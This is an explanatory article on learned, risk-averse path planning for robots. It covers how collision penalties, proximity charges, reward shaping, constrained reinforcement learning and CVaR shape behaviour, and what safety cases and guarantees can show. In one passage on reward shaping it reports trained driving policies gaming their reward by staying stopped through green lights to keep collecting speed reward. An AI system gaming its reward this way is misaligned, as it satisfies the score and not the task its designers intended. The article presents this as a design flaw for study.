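# Learned, risk-averse path planning for robots around obstacles: what can be guaranteed and where it fails

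## How a learned planner steers a robot, and what a safety case must show

Path planning in robotics is the problem of moving a machine from one place to another without hitting anything. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote programs by hand that build a map, search it for a free route and follow that route. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to do part or all of this work for wheeled carts, walking robots and drones. Such a network is a *policy*, a function that maps what the robot senses to its next command. A *learned planner* is a policy trained on simulated experience or demonstrations to steer a robot around obstacles to a goal.

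With a learned planner, engineers don't have to foresee every situation and write a rule for it, but nobody can read the rules the planner learns. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that rewards and demonstrations, the two usual ways of specifying what a learned robot should do, give no guarantee about the resulting behaviour.

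*Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, a survey by Shen, Gupta and colleagues (August 2026), covers roughly 2015 to 2025 and lists service robots, warehouse logistics, crowd navigation and self-driving cars among the applications. In some of the systems it describes, the network issues the driving commands itself. In others, a classical planner stays in charge, and the network tunes the planner's settings, biases its search or predicts where obstacles will go. Others run a learned and a classical module side by side. The survey is good evidence that researchers now use learning at nearly every point in the planning process, but it gives no evidence of how many robots in service work this way, because it catalogues methods and does not count robots.

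### One control cycle

In *EIDA*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner for the Jackal, a small wheeled research robot. The planner's control cycle is typical and repeats ten times a second.

A LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, scans an arc of 270 degrees. Software divides the readings into 30 sectors and keeps the shortest range in each. It adds the distance and direction of the goal, the robot's current forward and turning speeds, and the same two speeds from each of the previous five cycles. These 44 numbers pass through a network with four hidden layers of 128 units, which is tiny by current standards. The network outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, and the software scales them to a forward speed and a turning rate within the robot's limits, here 2 metres per second and 60 degrees per second. A lower-level controller that predates the learned planner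 turns this command into motor currents. At full speed, the robot moves 20 centimetres each cycle.

The car-like robot in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also runs at ten cycles a second, but its network outputs a speed and a steering command, because a car cannot turn on the spot.

Unlike a classical planner, this loop has no map and no step that lists and compares alternative routes. *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina, 2023) describes the standard classical planner in ROS, the most widely used robotics software framework. The robot builds a map from its sensor data, and the A\* search algorithm finds the route through the free space with the lowest total penalty. A local method, the dynamic window approach, then picks the robot's speeds. It lists the combinations of forward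 and turning speed that the motors can reach by the next cycle, discards those from which the robot could not stop before an obstacle, and scores the rest.

The step in which the dynamic window approach throws out options is an explicit collision check that an engineer can read, argue about and fix. The learned planner contains nothing comparable. But a readable method isn't necessarily safe, and in simulated tests by Qian and colleagues, the dynamic window approach hit something in 37% of runs.

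Many robots use both. In *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025), a classical planner supplies the long-range route, and the network's goal is just the direction of a point 2.25 metres ahead along that route.

### Where the policy comes from

Most of the planners in the coming sections come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. After each step the simulator issues a *reward*, a single number. In the Jackal's case it is 2 points for every metre of progress towards the goal, 10 points for arriving, and a negative number for touching an obstacle. That negative number is the *collision penalty*. One run from start to goal, crash or time limit is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*:

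G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Qian and colleagues set it to 0.99. At ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds away therefore counts about 37% as much as a collision now (0.99 to the power 100). The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to increase its average return. Two million steps were enough here. They amount to about 55 hours of driving, which the simulator ran in about four minutes on one graphics card.

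A policy that occasionally collides can still have an excellent average return, so some researchers train on a risk-averse measure such as CVaR, the average return over only the worst fraction of outcomes.

The robot also never observes its surroundings completely, which the literature calls *partial observation*. The wheeled robot in *Beyond Specialization* (2026) has a LiDAR with 1,200 rays but cannot see a 90-degree wedge behind it, so its designers capped reverse speed at 0.5 metres per second, against 3 metres per second forwards. A single scan also shows where a pedestrian is but not which way the pedestrian is walking. Planners are therefore usually given past observations as well, and the one in *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points* takes the last five scans.

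The alternative to reinforcement learning is to learn from demonstrations. A person with a remote control, or a classical planner, drives the robot while software records what the robot sensed and which command followed. In the simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, the network is trained to reproduce those commands, so no one has to design a reward. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) trained a real mobile robot from recorded human driving, and they describe the standard weakness of cloning, which is that errors compound. A slightly wrong command takes the robot to a position that the demonstrations did not quite cover, where the next command is a little worse, and so on. For example, if the driver never got close to a wall, the recordings don't show how to back away from one.

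The quality of the drivers also limits a planner that learns from demonstrations, as the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes. Seo and colleagues found it hard to get demonstrations that were both careful and fast, so their method uses two separate sets, one from drivers who prioritized safety and one from drivers who prioritized speed. With reinforcement learning, the robot can instead crash thousands of times in simulation, and those crashes become training data.

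### Obstacles that move, and runs that fail without a crash

A robot that stops short of a static obstacle, such as a wall, shelf or parked pallet, is safe from it for as long as the robot stays put, because the space around the obstacle stays free. Stopping gives much less protection against moving obstacles such as people, forklifts and other robots, since a cyclist, for example, can ride into a stationary robot. The planner has to allow for where moving obstacles will be. Shen and colleagues add that they may react to the robot, so their future positions depend partly on its next move. A robot can also be too cautious. If it treats every possible movement of a crowd as a threat, it may find no acceptable command and stand still, which researchers call the freezing robot problem.

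So a run can fail in two ways, by collision or by never arriving. The *success rate* is the share of runs that reach the goal without a collision, and the *collision rate* is the share in which the robot hits something. They do not add up to 100%, because some runs time out. Qian and colleagues report all three outcomes for the simulated Jackal on 100 obstacle courses. In the figures below every planner had a route from a classical global planner to follow:

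| Planner | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach (classical) | 46.0% | 37.0% | 17.0% |
| Elastic band (classical; bends a route away from obstacles) | 57.7% | 9.7% | 32.6% |
| Learned, baseline | 80.8% | 18.4% | 0.8% |
| Learned, with a motion model fitted to the robot | 89.3% | 9.2% | 1.4% |

The baseline learned planner's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than the elastic band's, but the learned planner also hit things almost twice as often. The elastic band mostly failed by getting stuck, which is usually preferable to a collision even though someone has to free the robot. Reporting only the success rate leaves out the collision rate, which is the number that matters for safety.

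Shen and colleagues say that success and collision rates cannot establish whether a learned planner stays safe under rare, uncertain or adversarial conditions. One reason is that a situation that occurs once in ten thousand runs will probably not occur in three hundred. The other is that a small change in a network's inputs can change its output a lot. A rate measured on one set of courses may not hold under *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use.

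### Three kinds of assurance

If a collision rate is too weak, a safety case needs a stronger claim. Claims about robot safety come in three kinds, which people often confuse, partly because the word "safe" can refer to any of them in a paper.

A *deterministic guarantee* covers every run that meets a model's assumptions, including runs nobody has tested. For example, a robot that travels at no more than 2 metres per second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared or harder will stop within 1.2 metres (0.2 metres of reaction plus 1 metre of braking). If a wet floor reduces braking to 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 2.2 metres. The guarantee no longer holds, and the proof provides no way to detect this. The guarantee also doesn't prevent the robot from hitting a glass door that the LiDAR failed to register. *Safe Learning in Robotics*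 (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) explains that a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. In practice, engineers seldom prove such guarantees for the network itself. They prove them for a safety filter, a separate layer that checks each command before it reaches the motors.

A *probabilistic guarantee* limits the chance of failure under a sampling assumption, for example "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of runs drawn at random from this set of simulated warehouses end in a collision." *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses certificates of this form: with confidence at least 1−δ, the probability of a violation is at most ε for scenarios from a stated distribution. The simplest way to obtain one is to draw scenarios at random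 and check for failures. If the true collision probability were above 1%, the chance of 299 collision-free runs in a row would be below 5%, so 299 such runs support the guarantee in the example.

The guarantee allows collisions in 1% of runs, so a fleet that makes a thousand runs a day could have ten collisions a day without contradicting it. It also does not cover any warehouse unlike the simulated ones. People accept these limits because deterministic guarantees are often very narrow. Curcio and colleagues studied a quadrotor drone and a pole balancing on a cart, testing stabilisation rather than obstacle avoidance. For the drone, the region they could verify statistically was 224 times as large as the region they could certify mathematically.

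The last kind is an *observed rate* in tests, such as "The robot reached its goal without a collision in 20 of 20 trials." Qian and colleagues got this result with a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, while their baseline succeeded in 4 of 20 trials. This is convincing as a comparison between the two planners, but it is weak evidence of future performance. Even if the 20 trials were independent random draws from the conditions of use, they would still be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14% at 95% confidence. They were not such draws, because the team ran ten trials in each of two indoor layouts, and the failure rate could be different in a third.

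A collision penalty in training belongs to none of these kinds. Brunke and colleagues place penalties on the lowest of their three safety levels, where the method only encourages the robot to respect a constraint. Any assurance that a robot trained this way is safe must therefore come from something other than the penalty.

### What a safety case is

A *safety case* brings these pieces of assurance together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of a claim ("the robot collides on no more than one mission in ten"), evidence (test logs, proofs, analyses of hazards) and an argument that connects the two. The stated setting, called the *operating domain*, covers the places, speeds, obstacles and conditions for which the claim holds. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*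 (2025), someone has to approve the case before deployment, and the operator has to maintain it for as long as the system runs.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle as a small worked example. It sets three requirements before training. The vehicle must have at least a 60% probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones, and have at most a 10% probability of colliding with the obstacle. These thresholds suit a teaching example but are too lenient for a real warehouse. The operating domain allows the vehicle, goal, hazards and obstacle to start in any free position.

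In 1,000 random trials, the trained vehicle reached the goal in 60.2%, collided in 7.56%, and spent an average of 15.9 steps per mission in hazardous zones. The developers passed it. A separate verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6%, and the average time in hazardous zones rose to 23.5 steps. The collision rate was 7.6%, which was still within the limit. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle does not meet its requirements, because these starting positions are inside its operating domain. They advise revising the training and test plans.

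The example has weaknesses that the paper does not mention. With 1,000 trials, an observed rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 63%, so the first test did not settle whether the vehicle clears 60%. By the same arithmetic, the drop to 57.6% in 250 trials could be chance. More seriously, the hazard requirement limits the time on any single mission, while the evidence is an average over missions. An average of 15.9 steps is consistent with some missions of 40. The evidence is sound and the claim is clear, but the evidence does not establish the claim, and more trials of the same sort would not fix that.

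## How collision penalties shape behaviour

A collision penalty strongly influences how a robot drives, but it provides no guarantees. It determines how much collisions count relative to everything else in the reward, especially time. Designers rarely choose this weighting deliberately, but the training algorithm still searches for the behaviour that yields the highest reward under it.

### The exchange rate between collisions and time

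Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for a collision, which also ends the run. It loses 0.02 points per step, to discourage delay, and rewards are not discounted. The robot can take a safe route of 300 steps or a shortcut of 200 steps between shelves.

The safe route returns 10 − 300 × 0.02 = 4 points. The shortcut returns 6 points without a collision and −14 if the robot hits a shelf at the very end. If the probability of a collision is p, the shortcut returns 6 − 20p points on average, which equals 4 when p is 0.1. This reward therefore favours accepting a collision risk of up to 10% to save 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten steps a second.

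In general:

acceptable risk = (steps saved × cost per step) / (goal reward + collision penalty)

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 cuts the acceptable risk to 1.8%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes a penalty of 1,990.

The formula includes the goal reward because a robot that crashes never collects it. If the run continued after a collision, the robot could still reach the goal, and the acceptable risk would double to 20%. Ending the run is therefore an extra penalty, although it also affects how fast the robot learns. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) compared runs that end at the first collision with runs that allow several. Allowing a small number of collisions sped up early learning and raised the success rate in both test environments. Allowing 50 did worse than ending at the first collision, probably because the training data filled up with near-identical crashes.

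Discounting makes a robot accept much more collision risk for a faster route. The Jackal's discount factor of 0.99 per step shrinks both the collision penalty and the goal reward to about 37% of their value over 100 steps, so reaching the goal sooner is worth more even without a time penalty. In the example, this discounting raises the acceptable risk of a collision at the end of the shortcut from 10% to 38%. Removing the step penalty while keeping the discount lowers it only to 32%. A designer who sees no time penalty in the reward could easily miss this effect.

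The step penalty causes a different problem when something permanently blocks the way. In the undiscounted example, waiting 500 steps loses the robot 10 points, as much as a collision. If more than 500 steps remain before the time limit, the robot loses less by driving into the obstacle straight away than by waiting. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, describe this failure for self-driving cars, and their own reward adds no penalty when a run ends at the time limit. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, describes a small wheeled robot trained with 30 points for reaching the goal, a penalty of 30 for a collision and a penalty of 30 for running out of time. On those terms alone, a stuck robot loses the same number of points whether it crashes or runs out of time.

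### Audits of published rewards

The best-known check of such exchange rates concerns road vehicles. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared three drives: the car reaches its destination, it crashes halfway, or it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would rank the parked car above the crash. If a reward ranks them that way too, some mixture of successes and crashes has the same average return as staying parked:

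G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The value of p that solves this is the *indifference point*. Any car whose success rate is above this point scores better by driving than by staying at home.

The hypothetical reward discourages collisions poorly. A parked robot scores 0, a successful run on the 300-step route scores 4, and a crash halfway scores −13. Driving and parking therefore score the same on average when the probability of success is p = 13/17, so driving beats parking even if almost 24% of runs end in a crash. At 2 metres per second, that is one collision about every 225 metres. If the per-step penalty also applies to a parked robot until a limit of 1,000 steps, parking scores −20, which is worse than crashing halfway.

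Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and could do this calculation for nine rewards, published between 2017 and 2020. Under seven of the nine, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked, so no crash rate is high enough to make driving worse than parking. The other two got the order right. Even the strictest would still favour driving by a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the authors' rough estimate for drunk 16- to 17-year-olds. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which the authors say nobody should judge by road standards.)

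These numbers look absurd because nobody chose them as safety requirements. The eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had all adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead. If ten seconds of a warehouse robot's time are worth 10 cents and an average collision costs $1,000, the robot should accept a one-in-10,000 risk of collision to save ten seconds. The penalty in the example should then be 19,990 points rather than 10.

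A well-known objection to penalties this large is that they teach a robot not to move. An untrained robot crashes almost every time it sets off, so if each crash subtracts 20,000 points, the first thing it learns is to stand still, and it then gets no experience of driving safely. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but they don't think a permanently lenient reward is the answer, because a penalty small enough for an untrained robot is too small once the robot drives well. They recommend starting from a policy that already works reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves.

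Some later evidence supports both the objection and the first remedy. *Trajectory First* (2025) sharply increased the collision penalty for a simulated robot that had to press a button. With the standard method, the robot avoided all contact, even with the button, and its returns were close to zero. When training began from motions that already worked, every policy solved the task despite the penalty.

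Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) chose a small collision penalty for a more recent driving reward, in *CaRL*. Completing the route earns 100 points, and a collision ends the run and deducts 1 point. They explain that the penalty must be small so that, early in training, the car isn't punished for starting to drive. This reward fails Knox's test badly, because a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and one that stays parked scores 0. A car stuck halfway would even gain, on average, by trying a gap with a 95% risk of collision, because finishing the route would add 50 points and a collision would deduct only 1.

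But CaRL was the best learned planner in the paper's main simulated test, and it hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an older planner with a more elaborate reward. The reason is that a crash halfway also forfeits the remaining 50 points, which strongly deters a car that is likely to finish. So a bad indifference point doesn't prove that the trained car will crash a lot, but it does mean the reward won't deter crashes when the car's expected score is low, which is when caution matters most. A rule-based planner in the same test hit vehicles half as often as CaRL.

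Jaeger and colleagues ran into the opposite problem in a second simulator, where runs lasted only 15 seconds. The car drove aggressively to make quick progress because it had little future reward to lose. They fixed this by giving 60 of the 100 points for staying in the run without a crash.

Newer reviews mostly criticise the form of rewards and do not calculate what behaviour those rewards permit. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list a dozen driving papers that use a single flat penalty for any collision, and note that the main safety standards for road vehicles do not define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) comes closer to an audit. It represents the reward as a small state machine and, before any training, uses a program to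 search for violations of stated rules, such as the rule that no other reward may compensate for a loss of safety. This would catch a reward like the seven above with little effort.

### Why a contact penalty leaves almost no clearance

Even a very large penalty does not distinguish a near miss from a wide clearance if it applies only on contact. A robot that passes a pillar at a distance of 1 millimetre avoids the penalty, as does one that passes at 50 centimetres, but the wider path earns less reward because it takes longer. The shortest path around a pillar touches it, as a taut string would.

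In practice, trained robots keep slightly further from obstacles than they need to avoid contact, because randomness in the simulator means that a robot passing very close will sometimes collide. But they learn only as much clearance as that randomness makes worthwhile, so a real obstacle slightly larger than the simulated one may eliminate it.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to move its hand past two upright pillars to a goal. In training, each pillar had a radius of 30 millimetres, and the straight line to the goal always passed through at least one. The policy received the hand's position and speed and the goal's position, but nothing about the pillars. It could learn roughly where they stood because the layout was the same in every run, but it could not observe their size or their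 random movements of up to 15 millimetres either way. A rough equivalent for a wheeled robot would be a shelf that sticks out above its LiDAR's scanning height.

Hao compared two rewards. Both charged 0.2 points for every step in which the hand was inside a pillar, and 0.05 points for every step of any kind. The second also charged for proximity, starting 80 millimetres from the pillar's surface. At a clearance of d millimetres, the charge was

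1.5 × ((80 − d) / 80)²

so it was zero at 80 millimetres and rose to 1.5 points at the surface. Robotics researchers call this an *artificial potential field*, after a classical planning method in which obstacles push the robot away. Hao trained 30 policies with each reward, starting from different random seeds, and then tested them with thicker pillars.

The average minimum clearance was 9.6 millimetres with the contact penalty alone and 47.9 millimetres with the proximity penalty. The extra clearance did not significantly change the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision when the pillars were the same size as in training, but it made a very large difference when they were thicker.

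Hao also tested the obvious alternative, which is to make contact more expensive, and trained ten policies each with penalties 25 and 50 times larger:

| Reward in training | Clearance, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
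| Contact penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact penalty of 0.2 and proximity charge | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The largest penalty reduced collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% of runs to 1.0%, but it did not reliably produce a safety margin for other conditions. Only two of the ten policies trained with it succeeded in at least half of their runs with the thickest pillars, while all 30 policies trained with the proximity penalty did. Even with a larger penalty, training still maximizes an average over runs, an objective that risk-averse training changes.

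The policies with the proximity penalty could not observe that the pillars were thicker, so the hand followed the same path whatever the thickness, and each extra millimetre of radius reduced the clearance by a millimetre. At a radius of 55 millimetres, the average clearance was 22.9 millimetres, and 5.3% of runs ended in a collision. The penalty gave the hand a fixed buffer, which happened to be larger than the increase in radius that Hao tested.

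When Hao gave the contact-only policies the pillars' positions and sizes, they still collided in 83.1% of runs with the thickest pillars, so hiding the pillars doesn't fully explain the failures either. Hao suggests, but did not test, that a detour wasn't worth taking. Another likely reason is that every pillar in training had the same radius, so the policies had no chance to learn how to respond to a different one.

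The buffer lengthened the hand's path from 0.48 to 0.57 metres, or about 19%, and 5.7% of runs with pillars of the training size neither collided nor reached the goal. Doubling the weight of the proximity penalty widened the clearance to 67.8 millimetres and nearly eliminated collisions, but the path grew to 0.76 metres and three of ten policies never learned to reach the goal. Halving the weight reduced the clearance to 25 millimetres, and collisions with the thickest pillars rose to about 43%. The designer still has to decide how much extra path length to accept for more clearance.

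The contrast between 9.5% and 89.4% overstates the difference to expect on a real robot. The simulated hand could pass through the pillars, and Hao's reward penalised this only lightly. Each step incurred a fixed penalty plus the remaining distance to the goal in metres, so at 20 centimetres from the goal an extra step lost 0.25 points, more than the 0.2-point penalty for a step inside a pillar. Hao let runs continue after a collision because, in early trials where a collision ended the run, the contact-only policies ended up colliding every time. The simulation also checked only the hand for collisions, not the rest of the arm, and all the results come from one task with one layout.

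Hao did not vary the pillars' size during training, which many engineers would try first, or test any of the constrained methods described below. The argument about flat rewards doesn't depend on these details, and the small clearance also appeared with two other training algorithms (7.8 and 8.3 millimetres). The experiment is good evidence that a contact penalty doesn't produce a safety margin, but weaker evidence about how large a proximity penalty a real robot needs.

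### Charging for proximity

Penalties for proximity are common in mobile robotics. The small wheeled robot in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* receives a penalty that rises exponentially as it nears an obstacle, and at 25 centimetres the approach counts as a collision. This definition gives the robot a margin, but it also rules out any gap narrower than 50 centimetres, even one the robot would fit through easily.

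Distance is also a crude measure of danger. A robot driving parallel to a wall 20 centimetres away may be safe, while one heading straight for the wall at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away is one second from impact. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues therefore favours *time to collision*, the time until impact if everything keeps its present course and speed, and recommends combining a continuous penalty based on it with a penalty for actual collisions.

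In 2025 they tested a version of this combination on simulated cars at junctions without traffic lights. The risk penalty depended on the distance to the riskiest other vehicle or obstacle and on the car's worst-case stopping distance. The comparison reward had the same terms for progress, comfort and collisions but no risk penalty. Adding the risk penalty reduced collisions from 35.5% of runs to 19.6% at half the maximum traffic density, and from 62.7% to 38.8% at full density.

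Those are big improvements, but a car that crashes in more than a third of its runs is still too dangerous to use. Some of the gain also came from the car leaving the road instead of crashing, which rose from 0.2% to 7.3% of runs at the lower density and from zero to 12.8% at the higher one. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. A test that counts only collisions would miss these failures, just as it would miss a robot rolling off a loading dock to avoid a person.

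### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. It helps because a robot rewarded only at the goal may wander for a very long time before it gets any reward. But the robot may learn to collect the added rewards instead of doing its task. Jaeger and colleagues saw this with the reward used for Roach, which the car receives at every moment for driving at the right speed. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full reward. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the short green phase and wait for the next red.

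Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed, and examined eight of these closely. None of the eight described which rewards were guidance and which were the true goal, or offered any guarantee that the guidance was harmless. Only one discussed the guidance's undesirable consequences. One reward in the survey, for example, penalizes lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

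There is a form of shaping that provably does no such damage. As Hao recounts, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the *potential*, is any function that assigns a number to each state. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

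γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel when the shaping terms are summed over a run. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

Potential-based shaping can't make the best policy keep more clearance from walls. Suppose the potential is −2 near a wall and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The robot loses 2 points when it approaches the wall and gets them back when it moves away, so there is no net penalty for skimming the wall. The robot may learn sooner that walls are dangerous, but the best policy is still to skim them.

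Hao's proximity penalty has a name confusingly similar to potential-based shaping, but it changes which policy is best. It applies at every step the hand spends near a pillar and is never cancelled later. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the original reward described what the designer wanted. If the designer is indifferent between a clearance of 1 millimetre and one of 50 centimetres, the penalty is a distortion. If not, the original reward left something out, and potential-based shaping will preserve the omission.

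### Weighting collisions by severity

A flat penalty treats a gentle bump against a cardboard box and a full-speed impact with a person as the same event. Several rewards for road vehicles therefore scale the penalty. In the 2025 experiment by Abouelazm and colleagues, it grows with speed:

penalty = 0.5 + 0.5 × (speed at impact / maximum speed)

before multiplication by a common weight. A collision at full speed costs almost twice as much as one just above a standstill, so braking pays off even when the car can no longer avoid the impact. With a flat penalty, a car that is certain to crash gains nothing by slowing down first.

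Penalties are hard to scale because a collision can also forfeit other rewards. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a penalty of 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, but any collision also forfeits the 25 points for a successful drive. The total loss is 35 points for a vehicle and 40 for a pedestrian or cyclist, which is only 14% more, although the penalty itself is 50% higher. Leaving the road also carries a penalty of 15, so these terms don't favour leaving the road over hitting a cyclist.

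*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), also on simulated driving, gives collisions a base penalty, drawn at random between 0 and 3 during training, plus a penalty that increases with speed. Reaching a goal earns 1 point. When the base penalty is close to 0, a slow collision carries almost no penalty.

Legged robots in tight spaces can't avoid all contact. *PPL* (2025) trained a legged robot to move through crawl spaces with penalties that depend on which part of the body touches something. For the head, trunk and hips, the penalty also grows with the horizontal force of the contact. A reward encourages the robot to back away after a collision instead of pushing on. Force is easy to measure in a simulator, but for a collision with a person, the simulator would also need to estimate the injury and assign a number to its severity.

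### Setting a budget instead of a price

All the methods so far require the designer to pick a price for collisions and find out afterwards how many collisions result. *Constrained reinforcement learning* works the other way round. The designer sets a budget d for collisions, and the algorithm looks for the price. Formally, the policy should maximize its expected return subject to

E[total cost of a run] ≤ d

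where each collision might have a cost of 1. The usual approach combines the two into a single quantity, the *Lagrangian*:

E[return] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

The number λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, acts as the collision penalty, but it changes during training. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η is a small step size. If the budget is 0.01 collisions per run and the robot currently has 0.05, the penalty rises. Once the robot is below the budget, the penalty falls again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes λ as a learned price for violating the constraint. This is close to the gradually rising penalty that Knox and colleagues recommend, with the schedule worked out automatically.

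Choosing the penalty weight λ by hand can be difficult. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies for a simulated drone with five fixed values of λ. On a scale where 1 is the permitted cost, the policies' costs in one setting were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0. The smaller values of λ barely restrained the drone, while the larger ones eliminated the cost but reduced reward. The method that adjusted λ during training had a cost of 0.23 and balanced cost and reward better.

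The rule that adjusts λ adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising for as long as the robot exceeds its collision limit. By the time the robot complies, the penalty is too high and the robot becomes overcautious. Then λ slowly falls until the collisions return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that these swings cause violations during training. They used a method from control engineering to adjust λ in response to the size of the current violation and whether it is growing or shrinking, as well as past violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings further by estimating disturbances and compensating for them, though so far only in simulation.

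Even if the policy meets its budget exactly, the budget limits only the average risk across runs. If one run in a hundred passes a particular blind corner, a policy can crash there every time and stay within a budget of 0.01. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a single multiplier pools the risk from all states and so can't ensure safety in any specific one. A network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state addresses this, but it tends to make the swings in training worse.

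In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving car that stays in its lane only on average, which could be catastrophic. An average penalty of 10 per run could mean 10 on every run, or 100 on one run in ten and nothing on the rest.

Discounting also weakens the budget, because the standard definition discounts costs in the same way as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision 300 steps into the run counts as only 0.049 of a collision. A budget of 0.01 would then permit such collisions in 20% of runs. The budget can be quoted as a collision rate only if the costs are undiscounted.

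A limit on contacts, like a penalty for them, does not account for clearance. Hao points out that a constrained method accounts for clearance only if the designer includes it in the cost function. A policy that stays within its contact limit around 30-millimetre pillars therefore has no guaranteed margin for thicker ones.

Sootla and colleagues propose a stricter alternative that applies to every run. Their robot tracks how much of its safety budget is left and takes this as an extra input, so it can become more careful as the budget runs down. If the budget runs out, the cost of the task becomes infinite. In theory, a policy with a finite average cost then stays within budget with probability one. But no training algorithm can work with infinite numbers, so in practice Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large constant, which is again a penalty whose size someone has to choose.

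## What risk-averse training adds

Collision penalties and collision budgets both apply to an average over runs. Risk-averse training gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, usually through CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average return over the worst fraction β of runs. A smaller β means more caution, and β = 1 gives the ordinary, risk-neutral average.

### How CVaR ranks two routes

Suppose route A returns 12 points with probability 0.97 and ends in a collision, which returns −10 points, with probability 0.03. Route B always returns 9 points. Route A's average return is 0.97 × 12 − 0.03 × 10 = 11.34, so a risk-neutral planner chooses route A.

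With β = 0.25, only the worst quarter of outcomes counts. For route A, that quarter contains the 3% of runs that crash and another 22% that go well:

CVaR(A) = (0.03 × (−10) + 0.22 × 12) / 0.25 = 9.36

Route B scores 9 at every β because its return never varies, so A still wins. With β = 0.05, the tail contains the same 3% of crashes and only 2% of good runs:

CVaR(A) = (0.03 × (−10) + 0.02 × 12) / 0.05 = −1.2

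B is now the better choice. The preference changes at β = 0.22, so a planner that considers only the worst quarter of its outcomes would still accept a 3% chance of a collision to gain three points.

If the collision probability p is no larger than β, the CVaR of a route like A is 12 − 22p/β. This is the average return with the 22 points lost in a crash multiplied by 1/β, so in a choice this simple, CVaR only gives collisions more weight relative to time. Route A beats route B on average return if its collision probability is below 13.6%, but on CVaR at β = 0.05 only if it is below 0.68%.

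In messier tasks CVaR does more than that, because it gives extra weight to whatever makes a run bad, including long delays. But once crashes fill the whole tail, more crashes don't lower the CVaR score, as they would with a penalty. At β = 0.05, a route that crashes 6% of the time and one that crashes 60% of the time both score −10, so a very risk-averse planner in a tight spot may have no reason to pick the less dangerous route.

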